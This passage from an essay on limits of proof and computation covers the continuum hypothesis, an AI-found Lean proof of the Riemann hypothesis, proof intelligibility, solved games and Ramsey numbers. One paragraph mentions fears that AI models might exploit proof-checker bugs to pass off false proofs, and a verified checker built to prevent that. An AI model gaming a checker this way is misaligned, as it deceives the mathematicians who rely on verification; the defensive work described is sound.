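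Hamkins gives the example of an axiom that Chris Freiling proposed in 1986. If each real number is assigned a countable set of real numbers and two darts are thrown at the number line, the second dart will almost surely miss the set assigned to the number the first one hit. By symmetry, the first will also miss the second's set. Freiling's axiom is that, however the sets are assigned, there are two numbers neither of which is in the other's set. This sounds harmless but is equivalent to the negation of the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the real numbers can be put in an order where each has only countably many before it. If each number is then assigned the set of numbers before it, one of any two numbers is in the other's set, which contradicts the axiom. Mathematicians mostly distrusted the intuition about darts, because they knew of sets for which ordinary ideas of probability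 fail.

This reaction may depend on the order of mathematical discoveries. Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, imagines that Newton and Leibniz had described infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities of early calculus, as part of a second number system that extends the real numbers. Mathematicians would later have wanted axioms that specify this system uniquely, as they have for the real numbers. There is exactly one smallest system of the right kind if the continuum hypothesis holds, but several if it fails. Mathematicians might therefore have adopted the hypothesis long before Cohen, and regarded models where it fails as oddities. But Hamkins acknowledges that ZFC alone singles out one such system that fits inside all the others, so these mathematicians could have managed without the hypothesis.

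Pluralism has problems of its own. If every model of ZFC is equally legitimate, and ZFC is consistent, then some legitimate models contain a supposed proof that ZFC is inconsistent. Few people want to say that the question of whether ZFC is consistent has no definite answer. A pluralist can restrict the multiverse to universes connected by forcing, which all agree about arithmetic, but then has to explain why those are the right ones.

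Solomon Feferman reached a similar conclusion without supposing that there are many universes. In *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a Definite Mathematical Problem?* (2011), he argued that the whole numbers are a clear conception, but that the idea of "all subsets" of an infinite set is inherently vague, so no way of making it precise is uniquely correct. He proposed a set theory that doesn't assume that every statement about such totalities is either true or false. He conjectured that this theory can't prove "the continuum hypothesis is true or it is false", and Michael Rathjen later proved the conjecture. The result needn't persuade a realist, because it depends on giving up a law of logic that realists accept. But it shows that Feferman's doubts can be made precise, and that his theory doesn't indirectly restore the disputed assumption.

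### What a superhuman AI could add

If ZFC is consistent, even a superhuman AI could not prove or disprove the continuum hypothesis from ZFC. Levy and Solovay showed that adding standard large cardinal axioms would not help. An AI also couldn't test the hypothesis by calculation, because forcing leaves arithmetic unchanged, and so ZFC proves the same statements about whole numbers whether one adds the hypothesis or its negation.

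AI is already contributing to mathematics related to the continuum hypothesis. In *𝔡 = ω₁ implies 𝔞 = ω₁*, Pelayo-Gómez (2026) worked with Claude and GPT models to answer a question that Judith Roitman asked in the 1970s about two infinite sizes, 𝔡 and 𝔞. 𝔡 is the smallest size of a family of functions on the whole numbers such that every such function stays below some member of the family from some point on. 𝔞 is the smallest size of an infinite family of infinite sets of whole numbers in which any two sets overlap only finitely and to which no further such set can be added. Both lie between ℵ₁ and the continuum. Roitman asked whether 𝔞 must be ℵ₁ if 𝔡 is. Pelayo-Gómez proved in ZFC that it must, although set theorists had expected to show by forcing that it need not be. It follows that 𝔞 is at most 𝔡 if the continuum is ℵ₁ or ℵ₂, and therefore under both Woodin's present view and Martin's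 Maximum. Shelah had already built a model with a continuum of size ℵ₃ in which 𝔞 is larger than 𝔡.

An earlier version of Hoffelner's *On a local variant of the 12th Delfino problem* (2026) asserted that forcing could produce a model with two particular features of definable sets of real numbers. After further attempts failed, GPT-6.2 Astra found a proof in ZFC that the features are incompatible. *Global Σ-separation and fixed-level Π-uniformization in forcing extensions of L* (2026) used AI to build more complicated forcing models, and estimates that the higher levels would otherwise have taken at least another year or two. In *The perfect set property for ordinal-definable sets in single-real extensions* (2026), a mathematician found a new proof while studying ones that GPT-6 Astra had written. *On cover exacting cardinals* (2026), by contrast, states that no AI was used.

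An AI might do the same for the conjectures on which Woodin's programme depends. The HOD Conjecture is the claim that a certain proof exists. If it is true, even a mechanical search would eventually find the proof, and a superhuman AI might find it much sooner. Refuting it would be harder, because Aguilera and colleagues explain that its negation amounts to a claim that certain axioms are consistent, which one can establish only by assuming something stronger. An AI could also find a contradiction in a proposed axiom, which humans could then check, or show that an axiom solves many old problems in a unified way.

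For a realist, results of the last kind could be evidence that the axiom is true, and the AI might discover the size of the continuum much as physicists discover a law. But the evidence might never be decisive, since Martin's Maximum and Ultimate L could both be consistent and fruitful. For a pluralist, the AI would have discovered what follows from each axiom, and choosing between them would mean deciding which universe to study. On Feferman's view, too, an AI could prove a great deal, but it could not discover a hidden fact about the continuum because there is none.

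An AI that learned set theory from human papers would know universes where the continuum hypothesis holds and universes where it fails, so Hamkins's argument against an obvious new axiom might apply to it too. An AI that developed mathematics independently might adopt the hypothesis early, like Hamkins's imagined mathematicians, but its confidence would not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Hamkins cites the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who points out that we could not resolve the question by tossing a coin and adopting the result as an axiom, because we want to know whether the hypothesis holds. A realist would want to know what reasons the AI had beyond familiarity, and whether those reasons would also convince an AI that had started from a forcing axiom.

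## The Riemann hypothesis, proved before it was understood

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the prime numbers. After decades without a proof, some people wondered whether it was independent of the usual axioms, as the continuum hypothesis is. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician released a proof found with an AI. Computers could check it, but it was far too long for anyone to read.

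### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum is finite when s is greater than 1. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains how Leonhard Euler rewrote this sum as a product with one factor for each prime number, which works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

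*An essay on the Riemann Hypothesis* (2015) stresses that Riemann wanted an exact formula for counting primes, not just a good approximation. The formula starts from a smooth estimate and adds a correction for each zero. The correction from a zero with real part a grows roughly like x^a, so if the hypothesis is true, the smooth estimate for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million and the estimate is about 78,627, so the error is about 130, compared with a √x of 1,000.

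In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias, building on work by Guy Robin, proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that doesn't mention complex numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ

for every whole number n from 1 upwards. The divisors of 12, for instance, add up to 28, and the right-hand side for n = 12 is about 28.32.

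### Why independence would have implied truth

If the Riemann hypothesis were false, some n would violate Lagarias's inequality. A computer could confirm this by adding up the divisors of n and calculating the right-hand side to enough digits. ZFC can reproduce any finite calculation, so it would refute the hypothesis. So if ZFC can't refute the hypothesis, the hypothesis is true, which means it would have been true if it had been independent of ZFC.

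In 2016, Yedidia and Aaronson described a Turing machine with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis independent of ZFC would have come very close to proving it true. Suppose someone had shown that ZFC, if consistent, can't refute the hypothesis. Anyone who accepted that ZFC is consistent could then have concluded that the hypothesis is true, because if it were false, a calculation could refute it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the continuum hypothesis, since no calculation could produce a counterexample to it.

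Gödel suggested in a 1951 lecture that mathematicians' failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis might be connected with their using only the lowest levels of the hierarchy of sets. In 2003 Chaitin discussed adding the hypothesis to mathematics as a new axiom. The main evidence that the axioms in use were too weak was that nobody had found a proof, but human limits could equally have explained that.

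Forcing could not have shown that the Riemann hypothesis is independent, because it leaves arithmetic unchanged and so can't affect Lagarias's inequality. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1961 that forcing also can't change the truth of much more complicated statements, those of the form "for every real number x there is a real number y such that…", where the rest refers only to x, y and whole numbers. Such statements also have the same truth value in Gödel's constructible universe, L.

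Riemann's original version has this form too, since it is about all complex numbers and a complex number is a pair of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is about all sets of real numbers, so Shoenfield's theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also means a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have assumed the continuum hypothesis, and the result would still hold without that assumption. The continuum hypothesis is true in L, so the proof would work there, and the Riemann hypothesis has the same truth value in L as in the full universe.

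Proving the Riemann hypothesis independent of ZFC would have required a model of ZFC with a spurious counterexample, an object that counts as a whole number in the model but is larger than every ordinary whole number. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem provides such models for statements that imply the consistency of ZFC, but nobody had found a way to derive the consistency of ZFC from the Riemann hypothesis.

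### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. He announced it in a four-page note that did not contain the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes the proof as a Lean archive of 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that the work took months of repeated guidance from Alpöge.

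Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by an AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

1. Is the formal statement correct? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
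3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent programs compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The last question had become more pressing during 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people feared an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an AI do this unasked, but wrote a checker called con-leche and formally proved that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

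Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all the files on the day of the announcement. An independent checker then worked through the exported proof in under half an hour. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran similar checks on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on. Both found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

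The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved. Lean's theory is stronger than ZFC, so a Lean proof doesn't automatically show that the hypothesis can be proved in ZFC. However, mathematicians can normally carry out this kind of number theory in ZFC.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, explains the proof's strategy. The hardest part is an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. The limit is only slightly larger than √x and holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, the sums would exceed the limit somewhere, so there are no such zeros. Zeros off the line with real part 1/2 come in pairs, one on each side, so there are none with real part less than 1/2 in the critical strip either.

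The proof obtains the limit using a chain of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The rest of the argument is well understood.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein confirmed that it uses the same three axioms, and six checkers accepted it.

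*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* ("The Riemann hypothesis proof has just been cut by 99.5%, to only 76,000 lines"; Jay, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by volunteers to shorten the proof by deleting unused code. They found that this could remove at most about 8%, and that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original, while the rest built the tools it needed, including established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Making the proof much shorter therefore required new ways of doing the same work.

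Human-readable accounts have made slower progress. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems; its second version is dated 22 November. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it too leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. These accounts explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound much better than they explain why the bound is true.

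### Finding, reading and understanding

Three different human limits affect what people can learn from proofs. People may be unable to find a proof, read it, or understand why it works.

Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. The first proof was too long for a person to read in practice. At one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, reading it would take more than eight years, while the compact edition would take about two weeks.

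Sernau also released a readable edition, which has explanations and a clearer structure but is four times as long as the compact one, at about 300,000 lines. Someone could follow every line of either edition and still not see why the bound holds, just as one can check each move of a chess game without seeing the winning plan.

The main obstacle in the invariant subspace problem was finding the answer. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. An operator moves the points of such a space while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator moves every point in it to a point in the same subspace. In a complex space with two or more dimensions, but finitely many, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Mathematicians spent decades trying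 to find out whether the same is true in infinitely many dimensions, for operators that stretch lengths by at most a fixed factor and subspaces that contain all their limit points.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"; Antipov, 2026) puts the paper's length at five pages. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the argument, and that Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved its presentation. There was also a Lean version, but in this case people could check the argument themselves.

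AI can help mathematicians read proofs as well as find them. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

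### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that an AI has not solved a problem if people can't understand its proof. They first made the argument in September about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that people can't understand. They hold that a genuine solution needs both kinds of proof, and that a logical proof alone provides only an answer.

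They accept that intelligible arguments can also fail, because an inspiring idea with an incomplete proof may hold a field back. Masullo's draft shows how easily a long human argument can contain mistakes.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede apply the argument to Alpöge's proof. They add that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians often rely on one another's results, but in principle they can check a proof themselves. This point doesn't distinguish other proofs from Lean proofs very well, because each line of a Lean proof follows from simple rules, and a person with enough time could in principle check those lines too. In practice, nearly everyone has to trust either other mathematicians or software.

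Their point about ideas is stronger. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. The proof about the Euler equations for fluids without friction came first because it had a human-readable write-up. The Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy was clear but it still needed a proper paper. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected that digesting it would take some time, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge for help.

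On this view, understanding is a matter of degree and can come after the proof. The compact edition and the first guides appeared within days, which supports that view. But AI did much of this work, and a shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. Scott Aaronson, quoted by Torres, expected extracting the ideas to take years.

Written explanations can also differ from the formal proof. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the written proof published with it. A clear guide to the Riemann proof could have the same defect, and only a careful comparison with the Lean code would reveal it.

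Even a proof nobody understands can be useful. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) proves a theorem about sums of powers of primes, assuming the generalised hypothesis. The paper notes that anyone who accepts the Lean proof can drop this assumption, although it keeps the conditional wording for now. Calling the proof an "empty triumph" is therefore too strong. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true and can build on it, but most also want to know why it is true.

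In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) argues that proofs earned academic credit because they used to be good evidence of understanding. Sanderson proposes giving similar credit to people who make an existing proof intelligible through a "motivated explanation".

### Theorems with no short proof

Some fairly short theorems have only enormously long proofs. In any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a computer could determine whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that limit. For a system that proves only true statements, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, because the system can prove that a program halts exactly when it does.

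Gödel's speed-up theorem, announced in 1936, states that stronger axioms can make some proofs much shorter. For example, the methods of his incompleteness theorems let one write, for a consistent system F, a statement S that means "S has no proof in F with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If F had such a proof, F would also have a proof that it exists, which would refute S and make F inconsistent. S is therefore true. One can prove S in F by checking every string below that length and finding that none is a proof of S, but this takes at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

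If we add the axiom that F is consistent, the argument in the last paragraph becomes a short proof of S. More generally, for any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are theorems whose shortest proof has length n in the stronger system and more than g(n) in the weaker one.

This limit applies to every reader and every prover. A superhuman AI could not write a short proof of S in F, because none exists. It could adopt the stronger axiom, but so could a human.

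The length of the first Riemann proof was not an example of this. The compact edition proves the same theorems from the same axioms and is about 230 times shorter, so most of the original's length came from how Alpöge and Claude had built it. Nobody knows how short a proof could be. In principle, a computer could find the shortest by checking all possible proofs in order of length, and the search would be certain to end because a proof exists. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so the search would be hopeless in practice. Whether a much faster general way to find short proofs exists is closely related to the P versus NP question, which was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

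## Checkers and Ramsey numbers: answers that cost too much to compute

No one can work through every position in chess, but a resource limit like this can disappear if someone finds a method that checks far fewer cases.

### The proof that checkers is a draw

Checkers, known in Britain as draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They began work in 1989, which Schaeffer (2007) later called naïve given the number of positions and the computers of the time.

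The team worked from both ends of the game. Starting at the end, they computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two pieces, and so on. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result they had already computed, and endless repetition counts as a draw. By 2005 their databases covered all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Computing the positions with up to eight pieces had taken them seven years, ending in 1996, but in 2001 newer computers repeated that work in a month.

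Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached the databases. Play reaches them fairly soon because players must capture whenever they can. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Counting the databases, the team needed about one in four million of the game's positions.

A proof that checkers is a draw can skip most lines of play because it needs only a strategy for each player that never loses. Each strategy must answer every move the opponent could make, but it needs only one good reply to each. If every position offers b moves and a game lasts d moves, there are b^d lines of play, but in the best case a proof has to follow only about b^(d/2) of them. The checkers proof required solving only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

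Neither databases nor forward search would have worked alone. Databases for the whole game would have taken up about 10¹⁸ bytes, even with excellent compression. Forward search without databases would have had to examine about 10²¹ positions, even on very optimistic assumptions, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that this would take more than a lifetime.

Checkers is "weakly" solved, meaning a program can play perfectly from the starting position. This guarantees at least a draw, but if the opponent blunders, the solution may not show how to win. A strong solution would give the result of every possible position.

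### Othello and chess

Schaeffer and colleagues expected Othello, which has an estimated 10²⁸ positions, to be the next game solved. In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Takizawa proved that it too is a draw. He used an existing program, Edax, to estimate the results of about three million positions with 50 empty squares. From these he chose 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove a draw. He then confirmed every prediction by solving 1.5 billion later positions. Because the estimates only guided the search, a bad one could slow it down without making the proof wrong.

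The Othello search covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. That is roughly 15,000 times as many as the forward search for checkers covered, but less than one in six billion of the estimated total for Othello.

Programs play chess far better than any human, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰. The searches that solved checkers and Othello each covered very roughly the game's total number of positions raised to the power 2/3. If chess followed the same pattern, a million processor cores working at the speed Takizawa reports would need between about 400,000 and two trillion years to solve it. Two games are weak evidence for such a rule, but the estimate suggests why Takizawa thinks chess may need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

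### The party problem

A party must have at least six people to guarantee that it includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)* (Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a well-known puzzle. In mathematical terms, each person is a point, and the line between any two points is red if the two people know each other and blue if they don't. The Ramsey number R(j, k) is the smallest number of points for which every such colouring contains j points joined only by red lines or k points joined only by blue ones, so R(3, 3) is six.

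Five people are not enough. If they sit at a round table and each knows only the two people in the neighbouring seats, any three of them include two neighbours, who know each other, and two people who aren't neighbours and so don't know each other.

Six people are always enough. Any one of them, say Ann, either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If any two of those three know each other, they and Ann all know one another. Otherwise, the three are strangers to one another. If Ann is instead a stranger to three people, the same argument works with "know" and "stranger" exchanged. So R(3, 3) = 6.

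A similar argument shows that R(4, 4) is at most 18. At a party of 18, Ann either knows at least nine of the other 17 people or is a stranger to at least nine. Suppose she knows nine. Because R(3, 4) = 9, those nine include either three who all know each other, and so form a group of four with Ann, or four who are all strangers to each other. Robert Greenwood and Andrew Gleason proved in 1955 that R(4, 4) is exactly 18. The proof doesn't need a computer, even though the 153 lines connecting 18 points can be coloured in about 10⁴⁶ ways, far too many to list.

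### What mathematicians know about R(5, 5) and R(6, 6)

Larger Ramsey numbers are much harder to find. According to Macdonald (2026), in *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*, mathematicians know fewer than 30 exactly. Radziszowski (1994), in *Small Ramsey Numbers*, a survey with a revised edition from April 2026, gives these bounds:

43 ≤ R(5, 5) ≤ 46 and 102 ≤ R(6, 6) ≤ 160.

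The lower bound of 43 dates from 1989, when Geoffrey Exoo found a colouring of 42 points with no five joined in a single colour. Anyone can check the colouring by computer, because 42 points contain only 850,668 groups of five. An upper bound is harder to prove because it requires ruling out every possible colouring.

Most specialists believe that R(5, 5) is 43. Researchers know 656 suitable colourings of 42 points but have never found one of 43, despite long computer searches. Angeltveit and McKay (2017) add in *R(5,5) ≤ 48* that any other suitable colouring of 42 points would have to be very different from the known ones, sharing no 37-point part with any of them.

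AI has recently improved some lower bounds, though not those for R(5, 5) or R(6, 6). Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, raised nine bounds using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites search programs. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (October 2026) improved two more, showing that R(6, 8) is at least 135 and R(8, 10) at least 345. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the first new colouring less than two hours after the author asked it to improve a bound. Kejriwal (2026), in *Small Ramsey numbers in Lean*, describes a series of other searches that used little computation, none of which improved a published bound.

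### Listing the colourings would exhaust the universe

The mathematician Paul Erdős used to joke about aliens who threaten to destroy the earth unless we tell them a Ramsey number. If the aliens ask for R(5, 5), he said, we should put all our computers and mathematicians to work on it, but if they ask for R(6, 6), we should try to destroy them.

To prove that R(5, 5) is 43, one would have to show that every red-and-blue colouring of the lines joining 43 points contains five points joined entirely in one colour. There are 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 lines, so there are 2⁹⁰³ colourings, or about 10²⁷².

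Physics limits how many of these any computer could examine. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At the temperature of deep space, the Sun's output for a year would supply enough energy for about 5 × 10⁵⁶ erasures. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid releasing this heat, but its speed would still be limited. Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running since the Big Bang, would have processed fewer than 10⁹³ bits.

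Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Listing every colouring would take 10¹⁵² times as many, even at one operation each.

Renaming the points doesn't change whether a colouring works, so a program could skip colourings that differ only in the names. But 43 points can be renamed in only about 6 × 10⁵² ways, so at least 10²¹⁹ colourings would remain.

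Quantum computers would not make the list manageable either. They can't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel, as Aaronson notes in the header of the blog that carries *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). When a search uses no special structure, the best possible quantum method needs about as many steps as the square root of the number of cases. The full list would take about 10¹³⁶ steps, or about 10¹¹⁰ if all the renamed copies could be removed first. The smaller number is below Lloyd's estimate for the universe, but far above what an earth-sized computer could do.

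In practice, no human or superhuman AI could find R(5, 5) by examining the colourings one at a time, though they might find it another way.

### How theory can replace listing

Angeltveit and McKay (2024), in *R(5,5) ≤ 46*, proved that if every two of 46 points are joined by a line in one of two colours, there are always five points whose connecting lines are all the same colour. There are about 10³¹² such colourings, but the proof took only about 30 years of processor time, which a thousand processors could complete in eleven days.

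Suppose a party of 46 has no five people who all know each other and no five who are all strangers. Then a guest named Ann knows at most 24 others. If she knew 25, they would include either five who are all strangers or four who all know each other, because R(4, 5) = 25. Either would contradict the assumption, since the four would form a group of five with Ann. By the same argument, she is a stranger to at most 24 people, so she knows between 21 and 24 of the other 45.

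There are still far too many possible patterns of acquaintance among the people Ann knows, about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ if she knows 21 people. Angeltveit and McKay avoided listing most of these patterns by using an equation. It uses a number for each guest, which depends on how many pairs of the guest's acquaintances know each other and how many pairs of people the guest doesn't know are acquainted with each other. These numbers must add up to zero over the whole party. But an ordinary guest contributes at least 1, so the total for a party of 46 ordinary guests would be at least 46.

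For the total to be zero, the party would need at least ten exceptional groups. An exceptional group is either a guest's acquaintances, when unusually many pairs among them know each other, or the people a guest doesn't know, when unusually few pairs among them do. Swapping the colours turns the second kind into the first, and there are only about 376,000 patterns for the first kind.

Of any ten exceptional groups, at least five are of the same kind. If five guests have exceptional groups of acquaintances, two of those guests must know each other, because the party has no five guests who are all strangers to one another. A computer can therefore take two patterns from the list, overlap them as they would for two guests who know each other, and try to fill in more of the party. Angeltveit and McKay also proved that they could skip some of the slowest combinations. None of the remaining combinations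 led to a complete party of 46, so no such party exists.

They wrote separate programs, mostly using different methods, so that they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. The second set of calculations took another 50 years of processor time.

*Progress on R(5). Will there be more?* (Gasarch and Fortnow, 2024) discusses whether anyone will find the exact value. Bill Gasarch guesses that lowering the upper bound to 45 may take 3,000 years of processor time. If so, 30,000 processors could do it in about five weeks, although getting from 45 to 43 might be much harder. Gasarch had asked Radziszowski, Angeltveit and McKay whether AI or programs for solving logic puzzles would help, and all of them thought not. Lance Fortnow found that hard to believe, and bet Gasarch a dinner that someone will prove the exact value by 2040. The experts answered before AI systems began solving famous open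 problems, so their pessimism about AI is now less convincing.

### P versus NP

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a problem requires grows with its size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in at most about nᵏ steps, where n is the size of the input and k is a fixed number. NP contains those for which a proposed solution can be checked that quickly. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem for which it can quickly check a solution.

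The question of whether R(5, 5) is greater than 43 can be written as a logic puzzle with 903 unknowns, one for the colour of each line, and 1,925,196 rules, which forbid the lines joining any five points from being all red or all blue. Checking a proposed colouring is easy. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved independently in the early 1970s that logic puzzles of this general type are among the hardest problems in NP, meaning that a fast method for solving all of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

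If P equals NP, some algorithm solves these puzzles in at most nᵏ steps for a fixed k. But k could be 100, which would make the algorithm useless in practice. If P and NP differ, every algorithm is slow on some large puzzles, but the puzzle for R(5, 5) might not be one of them.

Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Quanta Magazine reports that in late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checked proofs of a related conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Valiant's classes, VP and VNP, resemble P and NP but concern calculations with a wider range of numbers than 0 and 1. The proofs use the permanent of a square table of numbers to show that VP and VNP differ. Each way of choosing one number from every row and column gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant subtracts half of the products instead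 of adding them, and there is a fast way to calculate it. The new proofs show that no comparably fast arithmetic method exists for the permanent. Many experts had thought this must be proved before P versus NP could be resolved, but nobody knows whether the new proofs will help resolve it.

### Checkers on larger boards

In 1984 J. M. Robson proved that deciding which player can force a win from a given checkers position on an n × n board requires exponential time. For any fixed k, every algorithm takes more than nᵏ steps on some positions once the board is large enough. This formal limit doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, unlike the usual claims that problems in NP are hard.

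The theorem relies on Turing's diagonal argument with a time limit added. One can design a program that is allowed exponentially many steps and gives the opposite answer from each faster program on at least one input, so no faster program can solve the same problem. Robson showed how to translate any problem solvable in exponential time into a position on a large checkers board, so a fast method for checkers would solve all those problems quickly.

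A superhuman AI could not get around Robson's theorem by finding a cleverer algorithm. But the theorem applies only to the family of boards as a whole, not to the ordinary 8 × 8 board by itself. The results for that board would fit in a finite table, however long it took to compute. Schaeffer and colleagues found the result from the starting position 23 years after Robson's proof.

### When a better method appears

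A resource limit applies to a method of finding an answer, and a better method can remove it. Another example is the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Trying every selection takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni reduced this to about 2^(0.5n) by splitting the numbers into two halves, listing the sums for each half and looking for a pair that reaches the target. For 100 numbers, this reduces 10³⁰ steps to about 10¹⁵. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a method that takes about 2^(0.49n). The saving is small for 100 numbers, but it shows that 0.5 was not the lowest possible exponent.

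Robson's theorem shows that improvements like these can't continue without end for checkers on large boards. It is much harder to tell whether a single number such as R(6, 6) is impossible to find or just hasn't been found yet. There are about 10¹⁵⁵¹ colourings of 102 points, but a proof might need to examine only a tiny fraction of the cases, as the proof about 46 points did. Or every proof of the exact value might be too long for any computer in the universe to write down. Nobody knows which is true, and a superhuman AI that failed to find a short proof might not be able to tell either.

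## Rule 30 and processes with no known shortcut

For some processes, nobody knows a much faster way to find the outcome than to carry out every step. The best-known example is Rule 30, which the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram came across in the early 1980s while running simple programs to see what they did.

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour three cells, and a rule picks an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules of this kind. Rule 30 is

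new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

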